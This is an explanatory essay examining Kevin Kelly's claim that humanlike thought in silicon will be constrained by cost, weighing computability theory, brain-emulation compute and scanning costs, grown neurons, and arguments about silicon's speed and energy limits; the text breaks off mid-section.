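# Kevin Kelly's claim that humanlike thought in silicon will be constrained by cost

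## What Kelly argued, and what the theory of computation says about it

Kevin Kelly is an American technology writer, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine and a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. On 25 April 2017 he published an essay called *The AI Cargo Cult*. It ran first in the online magazine Backchannel and is also on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. According to Long Now, people shared it widely. Kelly was arguing against the expectation that computers will become so much smarter than people that they take over and perhaps cause human extinction, a view he attributed to Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others.

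He found five assumptions behind that expectation: that AI is already getting smarter than people at an exponential rate, that its makers will give it a general-purpose intelligence like ours, that they can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can expand without limit, and that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems. He countered them with five "heresies": that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless; that humans do not have general-purpose minds and AIs won't either; that "emulation of human thinking in other media will be constrained by cost"; that the dimensions of intelligence are not infinite; and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

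Kelly's third heresy is that cost will constrain the *emulation* of human thought in silicon. Emulation means running a brain's process on a different machine, closely enough to reproduce what the brain does. Most of his argument is not about economics, although the claim sounds economic.

### The argument in four steps

Kelly doesn't number his premises, but his passage divides fairly naturally into four. The *substrate* of a mind or a computation is the physical material it runs on, and *wetware* is living neural tissue that computes, whether in a head or in a laboratory dish.

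1. All computation is equivalent, but only given unlimited memory and unlimited time.
2. Real machines have neither, so two computing systems on vastly different platforms "won't be equivalent in real time".
3. Therefore the only way to get a very humanlike thought process is to run it on very humanlike wet tissue.
4. Such tissue is hugely expensive to create, and the closer it comes to human brain tissue, the more it pays simply to make a human, which takes nine months.

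In Kelly's argument, cost appears only in step 4, where it means the cost of tissue. The headline is about "other media", which in this essay mostly means silicon, but Kelly doesn't discuss what silicon would cost. He objects instead that silicon's timing would differ, and its thinking would differ as a result. He gives no figures for either medium.

This matters if one wants to sum him up as saying that wetware is the cheapest way to get a human mind. That's true of ordinary reproduction. It is false, by Kelly's own step 4, of tissue that somebody has to grow artificially. (Nine months also buys only a newborn. The competent adult whom people have in mind when they talk about human-level AI takes another couple of decades.)

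He adds that people think with their whole bodies, so a mind in a very different body would think differently. The gut, for example, has its own nervous system, which he says guides decisions that people think are rational. This is reasonable, and it makes copying human thought a bigger job, because the body has to be copied as well as the brain. But it doesn't favour tissue over silicon, because whoever simulates the brain could in principle simulate the gut too.

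Kelly welcomes this result. He thinks AI's chief asset is its unlikeness to human thinking, and he compares it to aircraft. Birds flap their wings, but engineers bolted propellers to a wide fixed wing, a way of flying that exists nowhere in biology. The comparison shows the need to distinguish *humanlike thought*, which resembles human thinking in how it works, whatever its results, from *human-level performance*, which means doing a task as well as a competent person, by whatever process. The third heresy could be entirely right and still put no limit on human-level performance. The reply that nobody needs an emulation relies on this point. Kelly does doubt that any one machine will outdo people at everything, but he gives his reasons in the first two heresies.

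A Long Now essay on intelligence takes from Alan Turing, the mathematician who founded the theory of computing, the view that a function is separable from whatever implements it, so a good enough imitation of intelligence *is* intelligence. The essay notes that opponents of this view think there are right and wrong ways of doing the computation, and that current AI does it the wrong way. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, is closer to Kelly's picture because it allows for systems with outstanding general ability that still fail at seemingly obvious tasks. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, thought it almost certain that machine intelligence would eventually surpass human intelligence.

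There is also some tension between Kelly's argument and other parts of his essay. Under the fourth heresy, he lists about two dozen kinds of mind that might one day exceed ours in some respect. The first is a mind like a human one that simply answers faster, which he calls "the easiest AI mind to imagine". This doesn't flatly contradict his argument, since a mind that is easy to imagine may still be hard to build. But the list later includes a mind that achieves immortality "by migrating from platform to platform". If the substrate shapes thought as strongly as step 3 requires, it is unclear in what sense it would still be the same mind after migrating.

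### What Church and Turing established

Step 1 leans on the Church–Turing thesis, which Kelly says believers in a coming superintelligence have misunderstood.

Some procedures, such as long division, can be followed step by step by a clerk with pencil and paper, with no insight or ingenuity. Mathematicians had long used this notion of a procedure loosely, and in 1936 Turing and the logician Alonzo Church each replaced it with an exact definition. Turing's was an imaginary machine with a head that reads a tape one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the head writes on the square and which way it moves next. Church's definition was very different, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* explains, the two pick out exactly the same set of mathematical functions. The Church-Turing thesis is that this set contains everything that any step-by-step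 procedure can compute. It isn't a theorem, because nobody can prove that an exact definition matches an informal idea.

Turing did show how to build a *universal* machine, which reads a description of any other machine off its tape and then does whatever that machine would do. In *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition*, Wolfram credits this idea with starting the software industry. Before it, people pictured separate machines for adding and multiplying.

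Kelly dates the thesis to 1950, but it dates from 1936. He may have been thinking of a different work, Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which asks whether machines can think. In *God Is the Machine*, Kelly (2002) had come much closer, dating the founding work to 1937. His 2017 wording is also slightly off. He describes the thesis as the claim that all computation above "a certain threshold" is equivalent. On a charitable reading, he meant machines good enough to be universal, but the wording sounds more like the physicist Stephen Wolfram's principle that all programs past some very low threshold do equally sophisticated computations. Kelly had described Wolfram's work at length in the 2002 essay, so he may have confused the two ideas.

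Despite these slips, Kelly is right on the main point. The thesis concerns what a machine can compute *eventually*, not how fast, with how much memory or at what price, so the universality of computers doesn't show that engineers will soon build human minds in silicon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also complains that the thesis is misread, and says that writers on the philosophy of mind are especially prone to this. Even *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay that defends the prospect of powerful AI, accepts that computability in principle is not enough. Its example is an ant that, given billions of years and galaxies' worth of notebooks, could perhaps come to understand human civilization, though no such ant has ever existed.

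Kelly treats thinking as a computational process and concedes that you can emulate human-type thinking on any substrate if you ignore time and storage. He doesn't argue, as some philosophers would, that a simulated thought is not a thought, so his case depends entirely on real-world limits on time and storage.

### From unequal speed to wet tissue

Two very different machines will rarely do the same job in the same time, so step 2 is sound, but it doesn't establish which machine is slower. If silicon were faster, an engineer could easily fix the mismatch by adding delays. Kelly needs silicon to be slower by a margin that no amount of hardware can close, and nothing in the passage shows that.

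Kelly comes closest to giving a reason two heresies later, when he discusses scientific experiments. He says that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and that a model of every molecule in every cell of a human body would run slower than the body. This is very plausible for molecule-by-molecule simulation, but an emulation of *thinking* may not need the molecules. Kelly's 2002 essay contains a useful counterexample, in which Dell computers run software for the Amiga, an older home computer with a different kind of processor. The Dell imitates the Amiga's instructions but leaves out nearly everything physical about it, including the atoms in its chips. The software still behaves as it should, and a PC of that period was fast enough to keep up. Whether a brain has a comparable level, below which one can safely ignore the details, is an empirical question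 that computability theory can't settle.

Kelly also says that the substrate "greatly influences the type of cognition that can be done well in real time", but within a sentence or two he turns this claim about speed into one about which substrates can produce humanlike thought at all. A slow emulation of a brain would still go through the same process as the brain, and if its surroundings were a simulation slowed to match, it would have no way to notice the delay. Speed does matter once the emulation has to catch a ball or hold a conversation, and Kelly is right that time can be a matter of life or death in the real world. That gives us reason to expect a slow emulation to perform badly there, but not to call its thinking unhumanlike.

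### Kelly's later versions

Kelly came back to the argument in October 2024, when the host of a podcast on science and religion asked him about downloading brains. In Hunger for Wholeness' *How to Face the Future with Kevin Kelly (Part 2)*, he cites the Church–Turing thesis again, with the same caveat about infinite time, but calls step 3 a conjecture. He also narrows that step, saying that "truly, absolutely human-like thinking" needs humanlike tissue, while a mind on another substrate "might be very much like a human" without being exactly like one. He doesn't mention cost, and much of his answer is about whether a downloaded person would *feel* the same.

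That is a much weaker claim than the one he made in 2017. An emulation very much like a human, apart from some differences in feel, would be most of what his opponents had in mind.

His recent writing on large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word) loosens step 3 further. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, a 2026 post on The Technium, he argues that human writing holds some of the thinking that went into it, so a system that distills the patterns of the writing also picks up "some patterns of human thinking". So dry silicon has achieved some likeness to human thought without copying tissue. He still thinks these models lack intuition, continuous learning and disruptive insight, and he suspects that making them bigger will bring diminishing returns. But he expects the missing abilities to need new algorithms or a different design, and doesn't mention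 wet tissue.

Kelly's tone on cost has changed too. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, an October 2026 post on The Technium, he estimated that the computing needed for a given AI capability halves about every eight months. Because hardware is also getting cheaper, he estimated that the cost halves every six or seven months, and he expects people to be able to run a model as capable as today's best on their own devices within a few years. In a November post, he added that AI "will never be costless". These remarks are about human-level performance rather than humanlike thought, so strictly speaking they don't bear on the third heresy. But he repeatedly cites the brain's 25 watts as proof that intelligence can be small and energy-efficient. He holds all these views tentatively. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, a September 2025 post on The Technium, he predicts that every current theory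 of intelligence, including his own, will prove profoundly wrong.

### How much slower is an imitation?

Kelly says in both the 2017 essay and the podcast that the substrate matters more as the computation gets more complex. For simple things, he said on the podcast, it hardly matters at all. Computer scientists can state this idea precisely in terms of *simulation overhead*, which is the extra work a machine does because it is imitating another machine. The important factor is how this overhead grows.

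Suppose the original machine takes T steps. With constant-factor overhead, the imitator takes a fixed multiple of T, such as 100 × T. With polynomial overhead it takes a power of T, such as T², and with exponential overhead it takes something like 2 to the power T. Suppose also that the original does 1,000 steps a second and the imitator does a billion, which makes the imitator a million times faster.

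| Overhead | Steps to imitate one second (T = 1,000) | Time for that second | Time to imitate one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × T | 100,000 | 0.0001 seconds | about 9 seconds |
| T² | 1 million | 0.001 seconds | about 86 days |
| 2 to the power T | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10²⁹² seconds | longer still |

With the constant factor, the fast machine always stays ahead. With the square, it stays ahead for about the first seventeen minutes of the original's running time, then falls increasingly far behind. With the exponential, it would not get through even the first second in the age of the universe, roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

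Kelly's claim about "the only way" requires exponential overhead, or a constant factor so large that nobody could ever build the machine. Ordinary computer designs can imitate one another with polynomial overhead at worst, and often with only a constant factor, as with the Dell and the Amiga. Quantum physics is the best-known candidate for worse overhead. The technologist Ramez Naam counts the modelling of quantum systems among the exponential problems. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes him at length and replies that chemists manage with approximations. Kelly would have to hold that thinking depends on large-scale quantum effects that no approximation captures, which he never says.

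A simulation that updates every neuron and every connection at each tick of a clock has an overhead of the first kind. Simulating the millionth second of thought takes as much computation as simulating the first. A single processor does take longer as the number of parts grows, because it has to update them one by one, while a brain's parts all work at once. This may be what Kelly noticed about complexity. But the remedy is more processors working in parallel and the wiring between them, and people can buy both.

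A constant factor doesn't make emulation impossible, but it could make it prohibitively expensive. That would be enough to support Kelly's claim that humanlike thought in silicon will be constrained by cost. It might also be enough for what the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta calls practical medium dependence, where nobody could feasibly reproduce a system's abilities in a fundamentally different material. Whether emulation is that expensive depends on how much detail a working copy of a brain needs and what it costs to scan, store and run that much.

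## What it would cost to copy a brain

Kelly says that only very humanlike wet tissue can produce very humanlike thought, but he hardly argues for it. Chirimuuta, who works at the University of Edinburgh, does argue for it in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), which considers what people could afford to run on other materials rather than what those materials could compute in principle.

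### Why living cells might be the only affordable medium

On her definition, a system's abilities are *practically medium independent* if there is a formal description of the system that meets two conditions:

1. People could feasibly run it on a fundamentally different material.
2. It is rich enough to account for everything that observers have found the system able to do.

Silicon and living cells are fundamentally different materials in this sense. "Feasibly" means with the resources people can reasonably expect to have, excluding unrealistic new technology. If no single description meets both conditions, the system is practically medium *dependent*.

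Either condition is easy to meet alone. Today's artificial neural networks run on silicon, but they leave out nearly all of the brain's chemistry, so Chirimuuta thinks they miss most of what a brain area can do. A map of every molecular interaction might be rich enough, but nobody could run it at scale. Ordinary computing machines meet both conditions. For example, an engineer could replace the metal disc in an old analogue calculator with a rigid plastic one, and the calculator would work just as well.

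Her argument that the brain fails the test starts from evolution. Signalling takes energy, and neurons take a lot of energy and material to build and maintain, but large nervous systems help animals survive. Evolution therefore favoured nervous systems that get as much signalling as possible from each unit of energy and material.

The most energy-efficient way to do that is to use whatever the material already does. Chirimuuta's example is an arm used for signalling, which carries one bit if only "up" and "down" count, but far more if the angle counts too, limited only by how well the viewer can tell angles apart. But a code made of angles is hard to transfer to an object that doesn't bend. She argues that brains are full of codes like this. Most of their signalling consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy, many closely related to the cell's ordinary metabolism. Neurons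 use electrical spikes, which take more energy, only for messages that have to travel far or arrive at a precise time.

If a simple description of the brain could run on silicon and do everything a brain does, the fine physical details it left out would be irrelevant to thinking, and the brain would be wasting their capacity to carry information. Natural selection would have eliminated such waste, so no such description exists. Chirimuuta concludes that humanlike general intelligence on digital hardware isn't feasible. Like Kelly, she allows that machines may have some alien form of intelligence.

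She credits the philosopher Paul Thagard with a similar argument from 2022. Thagard argued that even if thinking is computation, and so in theory independent of its material, other materials may need too much energy to carry it out. This is a good reason to expect different materials to use different amounts of energy, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is or whether it matters.

### Does thrift make every detail matter?

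The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini holds that neural computation is medium independent. He and Neal Anderson point to artificial networks that do computations similar to the brain's, and to how much researchers have learned about each by studying the other. The philosopher Zoe Drayson adds that the physical properties of neurons obviously affect *how* they process information, but that this doesn't tie the computation to neurons. Chirimuuta replies that medium independence means little if the non-neural version would need "a data centre the size of Asia".

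She is right that this is the version of the question that matters here. Kelly has conceded that silicon could produce humanlike thought given unlimited time and memory, so Piccinini and Drayson can be entirely correct without undermining his claim about cost.

Her resource argument shows that the brain probably uses many of its physical details, but not that a copy has to reproduce them physically. In the arm example, if a viewer can distinguish about a thousand angles, a digital machine can record the angle in ten bits. The machine also has to calculate how the angle changes, whereas a real arm moves without any calculation. Using ten switches and some arithmetic in place of one arm is wasteful, and natural selection would favour the arm, but the overhead is only a constant factor. The brain is also noisy, which limits how finely its details can matter. A copy doesn't need to track a chemical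 concentration more precisely than the neighbouring cells can detect it.

Chirimuuta also cites some evidence against her conclusion. In a footnote, she mentions a 2018 study by Anton Arkhipov and colleagues, who found that an extremely simplified model of a piece of visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. She accepts that neuroscientists haven't settled how much detail they can leave out. She also says someone still needs to estimate how much computing it would take to simulate a circuit's chemistry along with its electricity. Until then, she writes, it is unclear whether the obstacle is today's energy supply or something on a cosmic scale. Only the second would make step 3 of Kelly's argument permanently true.

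### The price depends on the level of detail

In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published rough estimates of the computing power needed to copy a brain at several levels of detail. The estimates appear in a roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford for whole brain emulation (a computer model of an entire brain, built from a scan). They are measured in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine does per second.

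- In a *spiking* model, each neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when they pass a threshold. The roadmap's figure is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.
- An *electrophysiological* model divides the neurons into about 10¹⁵ compartments and tracks the electrical state of each one. That takes 10²² FLOP/s.
- A *metabolome* model also tracks about a hundred chemicals in every compartment, of which it has ten times as many, and takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s.
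- Following single molecules takes 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

The spiking figure seems to be a mistake, because the roadmap's inputs of 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations each and 1,000 updates a second multiply to 10¹⁹. Carlsmith (2020) also pointed this out in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* The electrophysiological figure is right if each compartment needs a thousand operations per update, but the table lists a thousand per millisecond, which would make the total 10²¹. A tenfold error in either direction is small compared with the gaps between the levels.

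Joseph Carlsmith estimated a different quantity for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization: how much computing would be enough to *perform tasks* as well as a human brain, by any method, given the right software. He found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ was enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ was needed. He compares the exercise to looking at an old steel bridge and working out how many bricks would do the same job. The result is a number that would probably be enough, but it is neither the minimum nor a guide to copying the bridge. His range is therefore at best an optimistic low estimate of the computing an emulation would need.

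Carlsmith also gives a 2020 hardware price: about $10,000 for a V100, a graphics card that does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. For 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, a buyer needs 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10,000 cards, which cost $100 million. If the cards run constantly for three years (about 26,000 hours), that comes to about $3,800 an hour. The same sum for the other levels gives:

| What the machine does | FLOP/s | Cards | Price of cards | Per hour, over three years |
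|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks, low estimate | 10¹³ | a tenth of one | $1,000 | 4 cents |
| Human tasks, middle estimate | 10¹⁵ | 10 | $100,000 | $4 |
| Human tasks, high estimate | 10¹⁷ | 1,000 | $10 million | $380 |
| Spiking emulation | 10¹⁸ | 10,000 | $100 million | $3,800 |
| Electrophysiological emulation | 10²² | 100 million | $1 trillion | $38 million |
| Metabolome emulation | 10²⁵ | 100 billion | $1,000 trillion | $38 billion |

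These are prices for the cards alone, at their full rated speed, without electricity, buildings or staff. They are also six years old. Sandberg and Bostrom's more cautious trend had processing power per dollar rising tenfold every 6.4 years, and if that has held since 2020, everything in the table is now about nine times cheaper. An electrophysiological emulation would then need a little over $100 billion of hardware. (Their more optimistic trend had a spiking emulation running on a $1 million machine by 2019. On Carlsmith's figures it still cost a hundred times that a year later.)

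So the level of detail matters far more than the price of chips. When Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled people at a workshop on brain emulation, most expected the necessary level to be between the spiking model and the metabolome. Carlsmith notes that people who attend such a workshop aren't a random sample. Even so, the cost across their range runs from $100 million to $1,000 trillion. At the lower end, cost would constrain emulation about as much as it constrains any large scientific instrument. At the upper end, Kelly's claim would hold for decades at least.

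### What people have run so far

An emulation also needs memory and links between chips, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, identify as the main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized brains. They estimate that simplified models of a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons need about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent Nvidia chip, can do that much arithmetic but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs four to seven of them. If a human neuron needs as much memory as a mouse neuron, a model of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need between 4,500 and 9,000 of these chips.

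The largest simulations so far support this. In work that Zanichelli and colleagues date to 2023, a team led by Lu simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. An earlier Japanese model of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 nodes of the K supercomputer.

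Both teams used simple spiking neurons, which are at the cheap end of the table, and their simulations were still slow. If Lu's program had sped up in proportion to the hardware, running in real time would have taken roughly 1 to 1.7 million processors, not the 10,000 cards calculated from FLOP/s. The model also had as many neurons as a human brain but only about half as many synapses as the low estimate of 100 trillion. The price of even a simple emulation may well be a hundred times what the table gives. This is a serious objection to optimistic estimates based on FLOP/s alone, although better software and faster links could narrow the gap.

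Neither simulation was an emulation in the sense that matters to Kelly, because neither ran the process of a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up. Lu's team had no wiring diagram, so they inferred connections from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres across, then adjusted the model until its simulated scans resembled real ones. Each cube contains many neurons, so a good match is only weak evidence that individual neurons behave correctly.

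Simulations of smaller brains can be more realistic. The Blue Brain Project's detailed model of rat cortex has 4.2 million neurons, each divided into many compartments, and 14.2 billion synapses. Its builders had to guess most of the wiring by connecting neurons whose branches came close together. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and whole-brain models based on that map have correctly predicted how some circuits for feeding and grooming work. One graphics processor is enough to simulate a nervous system of that size, but nobody had yet simulated a fly brain in which all the neurons were active even at their resting rates. The overview of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the cost of faithfully emulating a brain with under a million neurons in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and suggests it could happen within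 the decade.

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the hardest case for the view that money is the main constraint. It has 302 neurons, biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, and a model of that size costs very little to run. Yet in 2020, according to Carlsmith, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations, and by 2025 the best models reproduced only some basic behaviours. Researchers lack measurements of how strong each connection is, how each cell responds, and what the signalling chemicals do. More computing power won't provide those measurements, though more money for experiments might.

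### The price of a map

An emulation of a particular brain also needs a scan of that brain. Researchers currently make such a scan by preserving a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, imaging the slices with electron microscopes and tracing every neuron from slice to slice. Software does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure agrees fairly well with a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the Trust put the cost of imaging a mouse brain at $200–300 million, with 20 microscopes running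 for about five years, and the cost of human proofreading at another $7–21 billion.

Nearly all of that cost is wages, so it is the part most likely to fall. When researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million working years, which nobody will fund. But Zanichelli and colleagues say that newer AI tracing has reduced errors so much that proofreading now costs about as much as imaging. If that holds for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would fall from billions of dollars to perhaps half a billion. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times larger by volume, and its raw images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), although compression could shrink them up to 128-fold.

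The map is a one-time cost, unlike running the emulation. A trillion-dollar scan is absurd for one emulated person, but the owner could run a thousand copies from it, each starting with an adult's skills. Kelly leaves this out of his comparison with making a human in nine months. Copying only helps if the map is good enough to run, and electron microscopy captures little of the chemistry that Chirimuuta thinks is essential. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now regard emulating a human brain as a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away.

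### Neurons for sale

Chirimuuta thinks that the only feasible route to humanlike AI is to build it from living cells, and that the technical challenges make this unrealistic for now. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling a very small machine of this kind, the CL1, which keeps about 800,000 human neurons alive on a chip and costs about $35,000. The company also offers access over the internet. In 2022 its researchers reported that similar dishes of human or mouse neurons got better at the video game Pong, sustaining longer rallies after a few minutes of play. The neurons did learn, but a simple program plays Pong far better on a chip that costs a few dollars.

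At that price, each neuron costs about four cents, and 86 billion of them would cost nearly $4 billion. This estimate is crude, because most of the $35,000 presumably pays for the machine rather than the cells. It is well above the table's price for a spiking emulation but well below its price for an electrophysiological one, so even per neuron, grown tissue isn't obviously cheaper than silicon. The neurons would also lack a brain's wiring, and the cells in a CL1 live for only about six months.

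## Whether silicon can beat the brain on speed and energy

Kelly assumes that humanlike thought is slower or more expensive outside living tissue. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have argued nearly the opposite, that the brain is rather poor hardware. Neither was answering Kelly, but if they are right, silicon has some very large advantages that could help offset the overhead of imitating the brain.

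### Bostrom's list

Bostrom made the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage, which gives these advantages in hardware:

- A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Anything a person does in under a second can't involve much more than a hundred steps in a row, so the brain has to do most of its work in parallel.
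- Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, and optical links carry them at the speed of light. If a signal has to cross the system and return within 10 milliseconds, a brain can't be much bigger than a tenth of a cubic metre. An electronic machine could be the size of a dwarf planet.
- A brain has to fit in a skull, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse.
- People can hold only four or five things in mind at once. One estimate puts an adult's long-term memory at about a billion bits, far less than a cheap smartphone holds.
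- Transistors are more reliable than neurons, and they don't tire after a few hours or decay after a few decades.

Only some of this helps an emulation. Unless someone edited it, a faithful copy of a person could still hold only four or five things in mind at once, and would presumably still get tired. Bostrom counts easy editing and copying among the advantages of software. He also granted that in 2014 the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of computers.

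Speed is the advantage that carries over most directly. Bostrom uses the term *speed superintelligence* for a mind that does what a human mind does, only faster. Kelly himself called this the easiest kind of mind to imagine. Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his illustrations, in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

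### The 10,000-fold claim

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the speed argument again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even unusually fast neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike, they conclude, a machine could do human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. With a billion cycles a second, the arithmetic is:

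1. 1,000,000,000 cycles a second ÷ 1,000 cycles per spike = 1,000,000 spikes a second.
2. 1,000,000 ÷ 100 spikes a second in a fast neuron = 10,000.

They mean the 1,000 to be generous. In the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they explain that it stands for 1,000 steps *in series*, each of which has to wait for the one before. Any number of transistors can work on each step. They imagine a spike going through 999 interactions along its route, each changing its strength in a way that affects the next. They admit that this covers only how a spike is passed on, not the neuron's "decision" to fire. Nobody knows how many steps that decision takes, though they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand.

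Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, had criticized this kind of reasoning a year earlier in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024). Erdil points out that a chip's clock ticks every nanosecond, but useful work takes longer. On an A100, an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU), even a read from the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A large language model might do 200 of these in a row for each token (a word or piece of a word). At 100 microseconds each, they take 20 milliseconds, so the model produces about 50 tokens a second, not far from human reading speed.

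This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that today's AI must think millions of times faster than people because its chips tick faster. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, because GPUs are designed to do many calculations at once rather than to finish each one quickly, and engineers could make the opposite choice. In the comments, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every connection in the network its own multiplying circuit, which he thought would make the network about a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, that would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100, a later Nvidia chip. Erdil replied that a brain-sized version on a single chip would be more than a kilometre across, and that the time light takes to cross it would limit the clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. That is 300 times the 1,000 ticks a second that the engineer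 assumed for the brain, well short of a million times.

The book's passage revived the same argument in 2025. Several critics objected that a spike involves far more computation than 1,000 transistor flips, and one wouldn't rule out billions. The defenders replied that this confuses the amount of work with the number of steps. More work per spike requires more circuits, but it needn't take longer if they run in parallel. One multiplication takes around eight clock cycles, so more than a hundred can run in sequence within 1,000 cycles. One critic, who had called the claim about thinking speed utterly false, withdrew the objection.

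Another defence is based on power rather than clock speed. One defender roughly estimates that silicon uses 10,000 times as much power per unit of volume as brain tissue. On this view, the brain is slow because it is limited to about 20 watts, and a machine with a large power supply and good cooling could run the same process much faster.

The defenders are probably right that nothing known about neurons rules out an emulation thousands of times faster than a person, but nobody has built one. The largest brain-scale simulations so far have run dozens or hundreds of times slower than real time, mostly because of the time it takes to move data between chips, which the book's arithmetic leaves out.

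### Faster isn't cheaper

If an emulation runs 1,000 times faster on 1,000 times as much hardware, an hour of its thinking costs the same as before. In 2022 Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, estimated that an ideal brain-sized computer would use about 10 watts at the brain's own pace of 1,000 ticks a second, 10 kilowatts at a million ticks and 10 megawatts at a billion. Power rises in proportion to speed in his estimate, so each thought uses the same amount of energy at all three speeds.

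He also noticed that a single GPU of that period could do enough arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory it needed. Someone who bought 1,000 GPUs to hold the network would have enough computing power to run 1,000 copies at ordinary speed, but couldn't simply use it to run one copy 1,000 times as fast.

Speed can still be worth paying for. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching together would be only a bit quicker than one. So a fast emulation might earn more than a slow one, but Bostrom's figures don't show that it would cost less per hour of thought, which is what Kelly's claim is about.

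### How far is the brain from the physical limit?

The brain is currently much more energy-efficient than silicon. By Erdil's figures, an H100 does about as much arithmetic as a brain but uses 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* that brains learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI. Yudkowsky and Cannell disagree about how much more energy-efficient than a brain a machine could eventually become.

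In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He attributed this to the thousands of ions a neuron has to pump back across its membrane before it can fire again. He meant the *Landauer limit*, the least heat a computer can give off when it erases one bit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

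The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, and its synapses handle between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ signals a second.

| | 10¹⁴ signals a second | 10¹⁵ signals a second |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per signal | 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules |
| Bits that energy could erase at the limit | about 70 million | about 7 million |

If each signal counted as erasing one bit, the brain would be millions of times less efficient than physics allows. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is right if each signal counts as erasing between 13 and 130 bits.

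Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, replied that Yudkowsky was out of his depth, and that a signal at a synapse does much more than flip a bit. The synapse multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection, in analogue form, and the number of charged particles involved represents the answer. Random noise in that number grows with its square root, so telling 256 levels apart (eight bits) takes roughly 256 × 256, or about 65,000, particles, each of which uses energy. Cannell put the minimum for all the brain's multiplications at 0.1 to 1 watt, and added about 1 watt for sending signals down roughly a million kilometres of nerve fibre. The brain runs on 20 watts, which is only 10 to 20 times his total minimum of between 1 and 2 watts.

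Most of the gap between half a million and 20 therefore comes from disagreement about which energy use is unavoidable. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil (2023) disputed three of Cannell's energy requirements.

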